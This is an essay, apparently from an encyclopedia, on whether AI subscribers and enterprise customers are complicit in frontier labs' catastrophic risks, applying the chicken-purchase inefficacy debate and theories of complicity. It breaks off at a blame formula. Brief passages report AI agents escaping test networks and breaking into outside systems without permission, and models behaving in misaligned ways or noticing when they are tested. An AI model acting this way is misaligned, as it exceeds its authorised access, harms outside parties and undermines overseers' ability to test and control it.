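# Customer Complicity in Funding Frontier AI Development

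## Who pays the AI companies, and what complicity means

Customer complicity in AI development is a question in applied ethics about whether the people and companies that pay for AI services share responsibility for the dangers the sellers create. The sellers are the frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta. The danger is catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that AI causes mass death, a permanent loss of human control or some comparable harm.

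Philosophers have long debated similar questions about sweatshop clothes and factory-farmed meat, where a shopper's money goes to someone whose conduct the shopper may deplore. Their arguments do not fit AI neatly. Sweatshop workers are already suffering when the shirt goes on sale, whereas an AI catastrophe has not happened and may never happen. A large part of AI companies' revenue also comes from other companies, some of which spend more in a year than any shopper could.

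### How customers pay

The monthly subscription is the familiar way to pay an AI company. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month and Claude Pro $17, according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell a $100 plan to heavy users, and OpenAI also has an $8 plan. Subscribers mostly pay for more messages to a better model. OpenAI lets free users send its default model ten messages every five hours before moving them to a weaker one, while Plus allows up to 1,280 messages a day, according to KBIA's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026).

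Usage fees are metered, like electricity. The lab charges for every token (a fragment of text about as long as a short word) that a customer's software sends to the model or gets back. A coding tool that reads thousands of files can use far more tokens than a person chatting. Anthropic calls this revenue "consumption-based," and most of it comes from businesses, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

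Firms can also sign contracts. Some pay a fixed fee for each employee with an account (a "seat"), some commit to a minimum spend over one or more years, and some combine the two with usage charges. A company or public body that buys under contract or by usage is an enterprise customer, and it may have little direct contact with the lab. Fried (2026) reported in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the online marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run for their cloud customers. Individuals can also fund a lab indirectly, and without knowing it, by subscribing to a writing app whose maker buys tokens from one.

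Free users are a separate case, because they pay nothing and every question they ask uses the lab's computing power. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT at OpenAI, told KBIA that subscriptions began as a way to keep the site usable, and that paying users will always be a minority. He also thinks OpenAI could quadruple their number, and many of the new subscribers would presumably come from the free version. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that consumer subscriptions may matter especially for improving models, since AI companies generally do not train on enterprise data. The same reasoning would extend to free users' conversations. So free users may well contribute something, but an argument about where customers' money goes needs extra steps to apply to them.

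### How much they pay

Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts. On October 26, 2026, it filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, as *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to The Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it was $16.29 billion, up from $1.16 billion in the same months of 2025. Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing that third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, which brought the nine-month total to $33.24 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). By these figures, quarterly growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, after revenue more than doubled in the second.

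About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from customers who paid by usage, according to The Indian Express (2026), which cited the prospectus. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that customers spending at least $100,000 a year supplied 74% of that revenue. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from accounts that it later found to be breaking its rules. Outside experts whom Fried cites suspect that many of these accounts were querying Claude in bulk to train other models.

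OpenAI had not published such a filing when Anthropic's appeared, so the split between its consumer and business revenue is known only from industry estimates. Egan and colleagues cite figures that put consumer subscriptions at about 75% of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and 60% at the start of 2026, against roughly 20% for Anthropic. Consumer spending may still have risen as its share fell, if business spending rose faster. The difference between the two companies matters to anyone thinking of cancelling, because household subscribers are OpenAI's main source of income and a minor one for Anthropic.

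Investors are still the other major source of money. When Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, the company raised about $79 billion, roughly twice what its customers had paid it since the start of 2023. But the investors were betting that customers would keep paying, so each customer's spending also had some influence on their decision.

### The ordinary subscriber

Egan and colleagues studied who the household customers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are, and how firmly they stay with one company. They used credit and debit card records covering 174 million American consumers and 114 billion transactions between January 2021 and April 2026. To be fairly sure of seeing each person's main card, they limited the main analysis to months in which the person made at least 20 transactions. This left 82 million people, according to Market Business News' *Paid AI customers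 switch providers as new models appear* (2026).

In April 2026, 2.9% of them paid at least one of the four companies, with 2.4% paying OpenAI and 0.5% paying Anthropic. Nearly all payers were on plans of $30 a month or less. People who earned over $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those who earned under $50,000.

Paying customers also left at a high rate. Depending on the provider, 20% to 45% remained after a year, less than for many other subscription products, and switching rose around the release of major new models. These figures count someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude as a lost customer, though that person still pays a frontier lab. The economists also built a statistical model of demand to separate people's taste for AI in general from their taste for one company's product, and found that the general taste was much stronger. If they are right, a subscriber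 gives up little by refusing one lab, and much of the money that lab loses will probably go to a rival.

The paper's card data leave out free users and company accounts, no journal has reviewed the work, and one of the four economists is a paid consultant to Fiserv, the payments company that supplied the data (he states that Fiserv did not direct the study). Other estimates are close to its main figure. The Bank of America Institute found about 3% of households paying in February 2026, and PNC Bank found about 2%. A panel of e-mailed receipts showed 4.5% of consumers paying for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in August, up from 2.1% a year earlier, according to Qazinform's *How much do people spend on AI every month* (2026). Estimates of growth over a year range from about 10% (Bank of America) to about 155% (PNC).

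PNC's analysts also describe subscriptions as "getting stickier", which may not contradict the card study. They put the average subscription at seven months, so most people could still quit within a year.

### The risk, in the companies' own words

Paying the labs raises a moral question because their products could cause harm. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic told prospective investors that advanced AI systems without adequate safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused them, weaponized them or gave them great autonomy. The first risk factor Anthropic lists is that its models have already behaved, and may again behave, "in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", as Mint reported in *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning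 numbers* (2026). It adds that a model may notice when someone is testing it, which makes the tests less informative.

The risk warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing don't show how likely the dangers are. Companies that sell shares routinely list every danger they can think of, as the finance professor Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and such warnings protect them from lawsuits. The blogger thezvi, who read the filing closely, complains instead in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down to sound like a normal business, but this criticism doesn't provide a probability either.

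Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been blunter outside the prospectus. In an essay of September 12, 2026, he urged the whole industry to slow down and wrote that an extra year or two for safety research could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). This admission is more useful than the one in the prospectus because it means that a lab's own chief executive thinks part of the danger comes from how fast the labs work, and that they could work more slowly.

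Smaller harms have already happened. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI said its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models. During a test, a swarm of them had used previously unknown software flaws to escape their networks, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic has disclosed that four of its models got into real outside systems without permission during security exercises, which it blames on a misconfigured test environment.

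### What complicity is

Complicity is responsibility for contributing to, or taking part in, a wrong that someone else commits. Suppose a taxi driver runs red lights to fit more airport trips into his day. One regular passenger knows this, but she likes the low fare and keeps booking. The driver commits the wrong, because he endangers everyone at the crossings, even on days when nobody gets hurt. Philosophers call him the principal. If the passenger deserves any blame, it is as an accomplice, because she knowingly helps keep his business going.

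Being complicit in a harm is different from causing it. If the taxi hits a cyclist, the driver ran him over, even if the passenger was complicit. Someone can also help cause a harm without being complicit in it. A dispatcher who sends the taxi down that street, knowing nothing about the red lights, is one of the causes of the accident but not an accomplice.

Benefiting from a wrong is a separate matter. The passenger's employer gains when she arrives early, but he neither pays the driver nor asks for the speed. Most people would hesitate to call him complicit, though they might think he owes the cyclist something once he learns how the time was saved. A resident who watches the taxi jump the lights every morning and never rings the police fails to prevent the wrong. That may be a fault of his own, but he does not contribute to the driver's.

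A paying customer can do several of these things at once, like the passenger, who contributes, benefits and fails to call the police. Someone who says that AI subscribers "have blood on their hands" may mean any of these, and the right reply depends on which. A customer who only benefits might owe compensation, while one who contributes has a reason to stop.

Suppose the driver always has more bookings than he can take. If the passenger stays at home, somebody else gets the seat and the taxi goes through the same red lights. Most of the philosophical dispute is about whether she is still an accomplice in this case. Some people think someone can be to blame for a contribution only if it makes a difference. Others think that knowingly joining in is enough.

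Both sides agree that paying the driver makes someone complicit only if the driver is doing something wrong. If an ambulance ran the same lights as the taxi and put the same cyclists at risk, the people who pay for it would not be complicit, because the crew would be acting rightly. The case against AI customers therefore depends on whether the labs are wrong to take the risks they take.

Moran reported that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. The obvious reason to call this wrong is that a catastrophe would harm billions of people who never agreed to the risk and cannot opt out. Buying a subscription may signal that a customer accepts some risk, but the customer cannot accept it for other people.

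In the labs' defence, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, points to diseases that AI could help cure. On the day of the share sale, he promised that Anthropic would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence" in its safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Another defence is that if a careful lab stops, a careless one takes the lead. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow down alone and wants the whole industry to slow down together.

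The comparison with an ambulance is weaker than it looks. Ambulance crews run red lights under rules that someone else wrote, when the patient cannot wait, whereas the labs have mostly decided for themselves how much risk is acceptable. The argument from competition has some force, since one lab's restraint might achieve little, but a taxi driver could use the same argument to justify running red lights because other taxis do. The charge is therefore most plausible in a narrow form, that some labs may be building powerful AI faster than their own leaders think safe, whether or not it should be built at all. This could be true of only some labs, and a customer would be complicit only in the conduct of the company she pays.

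Even this narrow charge connects to customers. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus, as The Indian Express reported, that it must keep releasing more capable models to attract customers and increase revenue, and that stronger safeguards can delay those models. By the company's own account, then, customer demand is one reason a slower pace is expensive.

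## Two views on whether a single purchase does harm

Anthropic's admission is about its customers as a group, so one subscriber could accept it and still say that the company would release the same models on the same day if she cancelled. This is the inefficacy objection, which holds that one purchase is too small to change what the seller does, so refusing to buy achieves nothing.

Philosophers have debated the objection mainly in the case of meat, usually with chicken as the example. Both sides generally grant, at least for the sake of argument, that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than the person who eats it enjoys the meal. They disagree about whether buying the chicken adds to the suffering.

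The objection is most awkward for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. If no single purchase makes a difference, they can't object to any one of them, even though the purchases together keep the farms running. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, admits that consequentialism would then fail in the kind of case it should handle best. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, points out that most other moral theories also count effects on welfare as reasons, so the objection matters to people who reject consequentialism too.

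### The crate of chickens

Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* (1975) popularized the case against factory farming, answered the objection that one vegetarian makes no difference in a 1980 passage that Budolfson quotes and attacks. Singer conceded that farms can't respond to one vegetarian, but argued that they must respond to some number of them. If every 10,000th new vegetarian saves 100,000 birds, and nobody knows who will be the 10,000th, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 birds. Singer considered that chance as good as the certainty of saving ten.

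Alastair Norcross made the same argument with different numbers in "Puppies, Pigs, and People" (2004). He imagined 250 million Americans who each eat 25 chickens a year, and an industry that cuts production only when 10,000 of them stop. Anyone who stops has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds a year, which is an expected 25 birds a year, as many as she would have eaten. Norcross said he had no idea where the real threshold was, and that it wasn't important.

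Singer and Norcross were both calculating expected harm, which means multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results. Kagan's version is the easiest to follow, because it is about one shop. A butcher doesn't ring the farm every time somebody buys a chicken. He waits until he has sold 25 and then orders another crate of 25. Kagan imagines a light over the counter that turns yellow when 24 chickens have gone, so that anyone who buys at that moment knows she is condemning 25 more birds. Real shops have no such light. The shopper knows only that she has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the order:

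1/25 × 25 chickens + 24/25 × 0 chickens = 1 chicken

She should therefore expect to cause as much suffering as if the butcher ordered a new bird for every bird he sold. The size of the crate makes no difference, since 1/144 × 144 is also one. But the order does need to be about as large as the number of sales that trigger it. Kagan thinks it has to be, because a butcher who ordered less would run out of chicken and one who ordered more would have chicken rotting on the shelves.

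Kagan then corrects his own story. Suppose the shop sells 67 chickens in a day. The person who bought the 50th set off the second order, but if she had stayed at home, the next customer would have set it off instead. None of the 67 purchases changed the number of crates ordered. If the shop had sold exactly 75, any one of the buyers could have prevented the third crate by staying away. So only the day's total matters, not a shopper's place in the queue. One total in every 25 is a multiple of 25, so the chance of making a difference is again 1 in 25 and the expected effect is again one chicken.

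Kagan allows one exception, but he thinks it hardly ever arises. If a reliable informant told a shopper that the shop reorders at multiples of 25 and that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken that day, she would know that her purchase was harmless. He accepts that a consequentialist would then have no complaint about the purchase itself, though it might still encourage other people to eat chicken.

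### Slack in the supply chain

Budolfson thinks shoppers are much closer to having had that phone call than Kagan supposes. His example is Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement. Richard has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month for years, and he prints 20,000 at the start of each month because they cost almost nothing to make. A neighbour buys the leftovers and burns them in his stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next time.

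If sales pass 18,000, 5,000 more shirts will be produced. For one purchase to have an expected effect of one shirt, the buyer would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of making the 18,001st purchase. Given Richard's sales history, her chance is far lower. The expected effect of buying a shirt is therefore practically zero, although the average effect of everyone's purchases is not.

Meat markets have slack too, because supermarkets and wholesalers always end up with some meat that nobody buys in time. They sell it to dog-food plants or to firms that turn it into animal feed. Budolfson argues that these buffers can be small as long as they are reliable, like a candidate's steady lead in the polls, which makes it almost certain that one vote won't decide the election. To affect the farm, a single purchase would have to get through the buffer at the shop, then the one at the wholesaler, and so on up the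 supply chain.

He also doubts that a signal would do much if it reached ranchers. Even if one purchase raised the price of cattle by a cent, ranchers might not raise more, because they tend to raise as many cattle as their budget and land allow and then accept the market price. In bad times, many feed the herd less before they shrink it. Others lease government land under a fixed number of grazing permits and use every permit. So the effect can become smaller as it becomes less likely, whereas Kagan's calculation needs a larger effect to offset a lower probability. Julia Nefsky, another critic of Kagan, thinks a factory farm probably produces as much as its space and money permit, and that a distributor who loses one butcher's order may look for another client.

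If the butcher in Kagan's example keeps plenty of spare stock, a purchase might have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering the order of 25. The expected effect would then be 25/1,000, or 0.025 chickens, which is one bird for every forty purchases. Buying would be wrong if a chicken's suffering outweighed the pleasure of eating forty chickens, rather than one as in Kagan's original calculation. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* (2020), thinks a chicken's suffering plausibly outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred, and on that view a purchase would be wrong even if its expected effect were only 0.01 chickens. The objector therefore has to show that the expected effect is close to zero, as Budolfson believes it is.

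### How the farms respond

McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, don't dispute that buffers exist, but they deny that knowing about buffers tells a shopper how close she is to a threshold. Hedden adds that a buffer moves the thresholds further apart without removing them, so a purchase is less likely to matter but may matter more when it does. Richard's customers could work out that they were safe only because Budolfson gave them the exact trigger point and years of sales figures. Hedden thinks even an industry expert couldn't say where the thresholds lie for chickens raised worldwide over the long run.

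Hedden also thinks Budolfson considers only how ranchers react to this year's market. Lower profits leave ranchers with less to spend on next year's herd and may discourage others from becoming ranchers. McMullen and Halteman, an economist and a philosopher, make a similar point about competition. Most poultry farms can absorb a small fall in price, but in a competitive industry there is always some farm that barely breaks even, and a slightly lower price may push it out of business. They also note that modern grocery checkouts record each sale and reorder automatically, so a long supply chain may carry information better than a short one.

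The economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk estimated how much total consumption falls when one person gives up a pound of meat or milk, or an egg. *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound* (Tomasik 2009) lists their estimates, taken from a draft of their book: 0.56 pounds for milk, 0.68 for beef, 0.74 for pork, 0.76 for chicken and 0.91 of an egg. The figures are below one because lower demand lowers the price, and other people then buy a little more. Their size depends on how strongly farmers and shoppers respond to prices.

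The figures don't refute Budolfson by themselves, because economists infer them from the behaviour of whole markets, and he agrees that farms respond when millions of people change what they buy. He denies that one person's effect equals the average effect of all buyers, so defenders of expected harm need an argument for inferring an individual's effect from the market's. *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) offers two such arguments.

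They begin with a million additional chickens, bought all over the United States in one week. If the 0.76 figure is right, farms will raise about 760,000 more birds. The average supermarket sells more than a thousand chickens' worth of meat a week, so the additional purchases would come to fewer than three chickens per store. It would be strange if the first of these purchases had almost no effect and a later one, made in a shop hundreds of miles away, had a large one. If they all have about the same effect, each must add roughly 0.76 of a chicken to production, because together they add 760,000.

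The other argument allows for buffers of any size. A graph of chickens raised against chickens bought would then have long flat stretches, where production doesn't change, and sudden jumps. A shopper doesn't know where on the graph the country is this year, since nobody can predict a total of more than nine billion chickens to within a million. She has to average over the flat stretches and the jumps, and the average is close to the effect per chicken of a large group's purchases. With a plausible spread of forecasts, Isaacs and colleagues put the expected effect at 0.68 chickens or more, though they warn against taking the number literally.

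They also address the worry that signals get lost on the way to the farm. Suppose shops sent their orders by carrier pigeon and only one pigeon in ten arrived. A single purchase would then have a tenth of its effect, but so would a million purchases. A million purchases plainly do affect production, so signals can't be getting lost at anything like the rate the objection requires. Richard Chappell, who writes the blog Philosophy, et cetera, draws a related conclusion in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020). If buffers are so large that it is pointless for one person to abstain, it is also pointless for any group too small to overcome them.

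This seems to me the better side of the argument about chicken, at least if the shopper knows as little as shoppers usually do. Budolfson did show, as Isaacs and colleagues acknowledge, that Kagan's "one chicken" doesn't follow from the mere existence of a threshold, but he hasn't shown that the number is near zero. The dispute is still open. Norcross has replied that the attacks on his and Kagan's calculations fail, whereas *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* calls attempts to show that individual vegans make a difference "unsuccessful or at best inconclusive." Schwarz (2025), in *The inefficacy objection and new ethical veganism*, suggests that being vegan may be morally good without being a duty, a weaker conclusion that would be easier to support.

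Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about facts that anyone could in principle find out, such as how farms respond to a fall in sales, how much surplus stock shops keep, and how much a shopper can know about either. Whether a chicken's suffering outweighs the value of a dinner is a moral question, and so is whether a small chance of a great harm is as bad as a certain small harm.

### Harms without a threshold

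Sometimes there may be no threshold to cross. Kagan borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a victim is wired to a machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. Each switch raises the current too slightly for the victim to feel the change, but all thousand together cause agony. Each person seems able to say that flipping their switch hurt nobody.

Kagan replies that a thousand switches cannot together cause agony if no single switch makes a difference the victim can feel. With no switches on, the victim says he is not in pain. If one switch feels exactly the same as none, he must give the same answer with one on, and if two feel the same as one, he must give it with two on. By the same reasoning, he would still say he is not in pain with all thousand on, even though he is in agony. So at least one switch must make a difference he can feel, and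 each person has some chance of making that difference.

According to Hedden, Nefsky objected in 2011 that Kagan's argument dismisses a very old puzzle. Taking one grain of sand from a heap leaves a heap, yet repeating this eventually leaves nothing. Few people conclude that removing one particular grain destroys the heap. "In pain" may be as vague as "heap," in which case Kagan can't infer that pain begins at a particular switch.

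Hedden asks how painful each state is, instead of whether it counts as pain. If every state were exactly as painful as the one before it, the last would be exactly as painful as the first, and it plainly isn't. At least one switch must therefore make things worse, even if the victim can't tell which. Norwood and Lusk offer a helpful analogy, which they apply to food purchases. Removing one ruler from a line of 5,280 one-foot rulers laid end to end makes the line a foot shorter, even though it looks the same from the air. Chappell takes much the same view as Hedden in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), arguing that in such cases either many people each do a very small harm or a few people trigger a large one.

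Nefsky later defended abstaining in a different way. In 2017 she argued that an act can help to bring something about even if it makes no difference to whether it happens. In another of Parfit's cases, many people each have a little water to give to a crowd of thirsty, wounded people, and each share, divided among them all, is too small for any of them to notice. Nefsky thinks that somebody who gives her share is helping as long as the thirst might still go unrelieved partly because too few people gave. Once there is certain to be enough water, another share is superfluous. *What Is the Point of Helping?* uses the same example and sides with Nefsky against Kagan.

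On this account, a person who stops buying chicken helps to reduce the suffering on farms, provided that the suffering might otherwise continue partly because too few people stop. She doesn't need a 1 in 25 chance of changing the result herself. Critics may ask why she should help if the result will be the same without her. Nefsky answers that helping isn't pointless while the outcome is still open and depends on acts like hers. This gives people a reason to help, which is a weaker claim than that buyers who change nothing are accomplices.

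### What the crate would be for an AI company

For AI, the best candidates for an equivalent to the crate of chickens are large decisions that a frontier lab makes partly based on its sales. A lab uses investors' money to sign contracts for data centres, then uses the data centres to train a larger model, which may be more dangerous than the last. An investor might invest at one rate of sales growth but not at a slightly lower one, in which case one subscription has a tiny chance of changing a very large decision. Hedden thinks meat purchases may also have their largest effects through investment.

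A subscription usually affects an AI lab's revenue more directly than a meat purchase affects a factory farm's. Budolfson doubts that one shopper changes even the farm's revenue, because a shop and a wholesaler stand between them. A subscriber usually pays the lab itself, so her payment adds to its revenue. The effect of that revenue on AI development is less certain. A lab with plenty of investors' money can train its next model despite a few months of poor revenue, and fear of a rival may make it do so whatever its customers think. Some of the customers it loses will also go to that rival, as the card records of American households suggest.

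The small number of labs also makes the comparison harder. Isaacs and colleagues argue that one chicken purchase does about as much as another because the market is more like a million independent shops than one big T-shirt business. Frontier AI looks more like the T-shirt business, because a few companies each decide how much computing power to buy. A company that expects rapid growth may buy more than its current customers need, as Richard prints more shirts than he sells.

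Their argument from ignorance applies better to AI. A subscriber doesn't know a lab's plans or how many other people will subscribe, so she can't assume that one more subscription makes no difference. But the argument also needs evidence that large changes in sales cause large changes in harm. For chicken, the 0.76 figure is that evidence. For AI, it would take an estimate of how much less a lab would train if a million subscribers left, and estimates of the effects of AI revenue are much rougher than the chicken figure.

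The analogy is weakest in the harm each sale does. Each chicken sold requires a bird to live and die, which is why Kagan's 25 purchases lead to 25 more birds. A lab trains a model once and can then sell it to a thousand people or a hundred million. Another subscriber uses some more electricity and computing power, but unless she misuses the model, her own use adds almost nothing to the chance of a catastrophe. Any harm from her payment comes from helping to fund the next model, and there is no reason to expect that harm to double if it takes twice as many subscribers to trigger the decision to train it.

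Suppose, for illustration, that a lab trains one additional large model for every ten million subscribers, and that a subscriber doesn't know how close the lab is to the next threshold. Her subscription has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing the lab to train another model. Suppose also that the new model adds one in a million to the chance of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people. The model's expected harm is then 8,000 deaths, and the expected harm of her subscription is 0.0008 deaths, or eight deaths for every 10,000 subscribers. A company that pays for 100,000 employees has a 1 in 100 chance of causing the lab to train another model, so it can hardly claim that it is too small to matter.

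If the model instead adds one in a thousand to the risk, the subscriber's expected harm is 0.8 of a death, which help with e-mail could not justify. If the lab learns from the model how to build safer ones, the expected harm may be negative. The two sides of the chicken debate disagree about how likely a purchase is to trigger a known harm, but an AI subscriber also doesn't know how large the harm is, or whether it is a harm at all.

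Nefsky's puzzle about vague harms is less of a problem here because catastrophic risk is a probability. Nobody would feel a rise of one in a billion, but it still adds to expected harm. The calculation is hard to trust, though. Chappell reports in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) that Nefsky is sceptical of relying on an extremely small chance of making a difference, and one subscriber's chance of changing an AI company's decision may be far smaller than a shopper's chance of triggering an order for another crate. On the other hand, Isaacs and colleagues cite psychologists who find that people tend to round small probabilities down to zero, so a subscriber's feeling that her payment can't matter is poor evidence that it doesn't.

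## The view that customers are complicit even if they change nothing

The philosopher Julia Driver (2014), in *Featured Philosop-her*, imagines Rebecca, who thinks sweatshops are immoral and cares about the people who work in them. Rebecca buys a blouse from a very large company that uses sweatshop labour because she wants it and believes, correctly, that the company won't respond to one sale. Driver thinks most people would still find the purchase morally problematic. If they are right, a purchase can be wrong for some reason other than its effects.

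In an AI version of the Rebecca example, she pays a frontier lab $20 a month for help with her e-mails, and the lab would train the same models on the same dates without her money. Philosophers have given several explanations of how she could still be complicit, and some fit her case much better than others.

### Taking part on purpose

Most people assume that they are responsible only for harms that they could control and that their own acts made a difference to. Christopher Kutz challenges both assumptions in his book *Complicity* (2000). According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, he is concerned with groups that do serious harm even though no individual member makes a difference. One of his main examples is the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War. No single airman's actions determined whether the city burned, but in the chapter *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz holds each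 airman accountable for the firestorm because each took part intentionally.

Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, tests whether this idea applies to shoppers. On Kutz's account, people act together when they have roughly the same idea of a shared goal and each voluntarily does something intended to contribute to it. They don't have to want the goal, so an airman who opposes the bombing and flies only because he fears a dishonourable discharge still shares responsibility for it.

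The subscriber does less than the reluctant airman, who drops his bombs so that they will fall on Dresden, whatever he feels about it. She pays so that her e-mails will take less time. The lab may want to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and her money may help it do so, but she doesn't pay for that reason and may never have heard of the goal.

David Schwartz, another philosopher whom Katz discusses, thinks shoppers take part in a company's activity anyway, because its whole purpose is to sell to them and because people identify with being consumers. Katz replies that someone who buys a dress wants to own it and doesn't share the company's goal of profiting from dresses, however much she enjoys shopping. Lawford-Smith reaches a similar conclusion in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?* Because companies are the ones exploiting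 garment workers, the only wrong shoppers could commit together is something like failing to resist, and hardly anyone buys a T-shirt to contribute to that failure.

Kutz's account applies to some AI customers. An enthusiast who buys the most expensive plan because he wants his favourite lab to reach superintelligence first shares its goal and means his money to help. So does a worried customer who chooses the lab she considers most careful, hoping it will win the race. Oddly, this would make the customers who have thought hardest about where their money goes more accountable than those who haven't thought about it at all.

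Lawford-Smith also objects to the principle itself. In her example, Manu drives picnickers out of a park by kicking their plates and spitting in their salad, so that his workmates can play rugby there. He acts for the sake of the game, so on her reading of Kutz the players are accountable for the spitting, though none of them asked for it. By the same reasoning, if an engineer sabotaged a rival lab to reach superintelligence first, the AI enthusiast, who only bought a subscription, would be accountable for the sabotage.

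### Joining the other buyers

In *Consumer Complicity in Factory Farming* (2014), Adrienne Martin looks at the group a shopper joins. She starts from the idea of a joint cause, which contributes to a result without being necessary for it. If six pallbearers carry a coffin that four could manage, each is a joint cause of its moving. Elizabeth Harman thinks contributing to a harm in this way matters morally. Martin agrees, but doubts it is enough for complicity, because people can be joint causes of factory farming in ways that seem innocent. Restaurants often make more money on vegetarian dishes, so a vegetarian who eats at a place that also serves factory-farmed meat helps keep it in business. So does someone who splits the bill with friends who ordered the meat.

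Martin thinks the person who buys the chicken differs from these diners because she joins a consumer group, whose function is to signal demand for a type of product. Companies plan around such groups and barely notice individuals. A shopper is in the group if she knows, or ought to know, that her purchase and other people's together signal demand for meat at prices that only crowded farms make possible. Martin also considers stricter tests for membership, such as whether the shopper identifies with what she buys.

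Labs must watch their subscribers closely, since investors are betting that their number will grow. It is less clear what those subscribers signal demand for. Producing chicken at supermarket prices requires crowded farms, but helping with e-mails doesn't require a model that might escape its developers' control. A subscriber who would be just as happy with last year's model resembles a vegetarian who buys something harmless from a business that also sells something harmful. A subscriber who switches companies whenever a rival releases a better model is more like a customer who orders the meat. Many subscribers may do this, since Egan and colleagues found that switching rose around major releases.

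A reader of Martin's essay raised a case even closer to AI. A restaurant chain uses the profits from its vegetarian dishes to open branches in places where cheap meat used to be hard to find, and the vegetarian knows it. The main complaint against the AI subscriber is the same, except that the profits fund the next model instead of new branches. The reader suspected that the vegetarian would be complicit only if she wanted the chain to sell more meat. Martin answered that wanting this doesn't decide which group a person joins. But the vegetarian's order signals demand for vegetables whatever the chain does with the profit, so she still seems innocent by Martin's test. Anyone who finds that hard to accept will also think the test too lenient on AI subscribers.

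Katz doubts that shoppers form a group in the sense Martin needs, because few of them have other shoppers in mind or are trying to achieve anything with them. Lawford-Smith accepts that consumers taken together are a cause of sweatshop labour, but argues that they can't be collectively responsible for it, because they have no way of making decisions together and so don't control what they cause. Most AI subscribers are no better organized. If the group can't be guilty, its members can hardly inherit a share of the guilt, so Lawford-Smith asks what individual shoppers are responsible for.

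Driver defends judging people as members of a group. *Review of The Moral Complexities of Eating Meat* (Lamey, 2017) describes her example, in which several people push a corpse into a river to hide it. One of them is so weak that her pushing adds nothing, but she is still accountable. The example is convincing partly because she is trying to help hide the body, whereas Rebecca, as Driver concedes, isn't trying to help anyone exploit workers. Driver therefore suggests that people should also consider how others could reasonably interpret their actions. That seems a poor test for a subscription, because hardly anyone sees it, and those who do would probably conclude only that the subscriber uses the product for everyday tasks such as writing e-mails.

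Driver's argument about policies fits a subscriber better. Even if one purchase has no effect, she says, a policy of buying surely does, and a policy's goodness is a reason to act on it. A subscription is already a policy, because it renews every month until the customer cancels. But twenty years of payments come to only $4,800, which would also make little difference to a lab with billions in revenue. The argument works better for a policy that many people follow. Rule consequentialists reason this way, judging an act by whether it follows the rules that would have the best results if people generally adopted them.

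### Contributing without making a difference

Chiara Lepora, of Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity more strictly in *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a summary of their 2013 book. They say that an accomplice makes a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong, and that this contribution must be causal or potentially causal. People who plan or commit the wrong together are all principals.

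Katz argues that a customer whose purchase changes nothing can still meet this definition, because people can contribute to a result without making a difference to it. Suppose ten thousand strangers each throw a rock at a man, all the rocks hit him at once, and ten would have killed him. No single thrower made the difference between life and death, but it would be strange to conclude that none of them helped to kill him. Similarly, if a motion needs three votes and gets four, each of the four voters helped to pass it. Lepora and Goodin reach a similar result by considering what could easily have happened. If most of the rocks had missed, any one of the others might have been needed to kill him.

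By this test, the subscriber contributes. Her $20 is part of the revenue that pays for the lab's computing power, and if enough other people had cancelled, the lab might have needed it. So she is complicit if the lab is acting wrongly, she ought to know that it is, and she pays voluntarily. Katz thinks the harder question is how much that matters when the contribution is so small.

### How much blame

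Lepora and Goodin have a method for answering it. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the method as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

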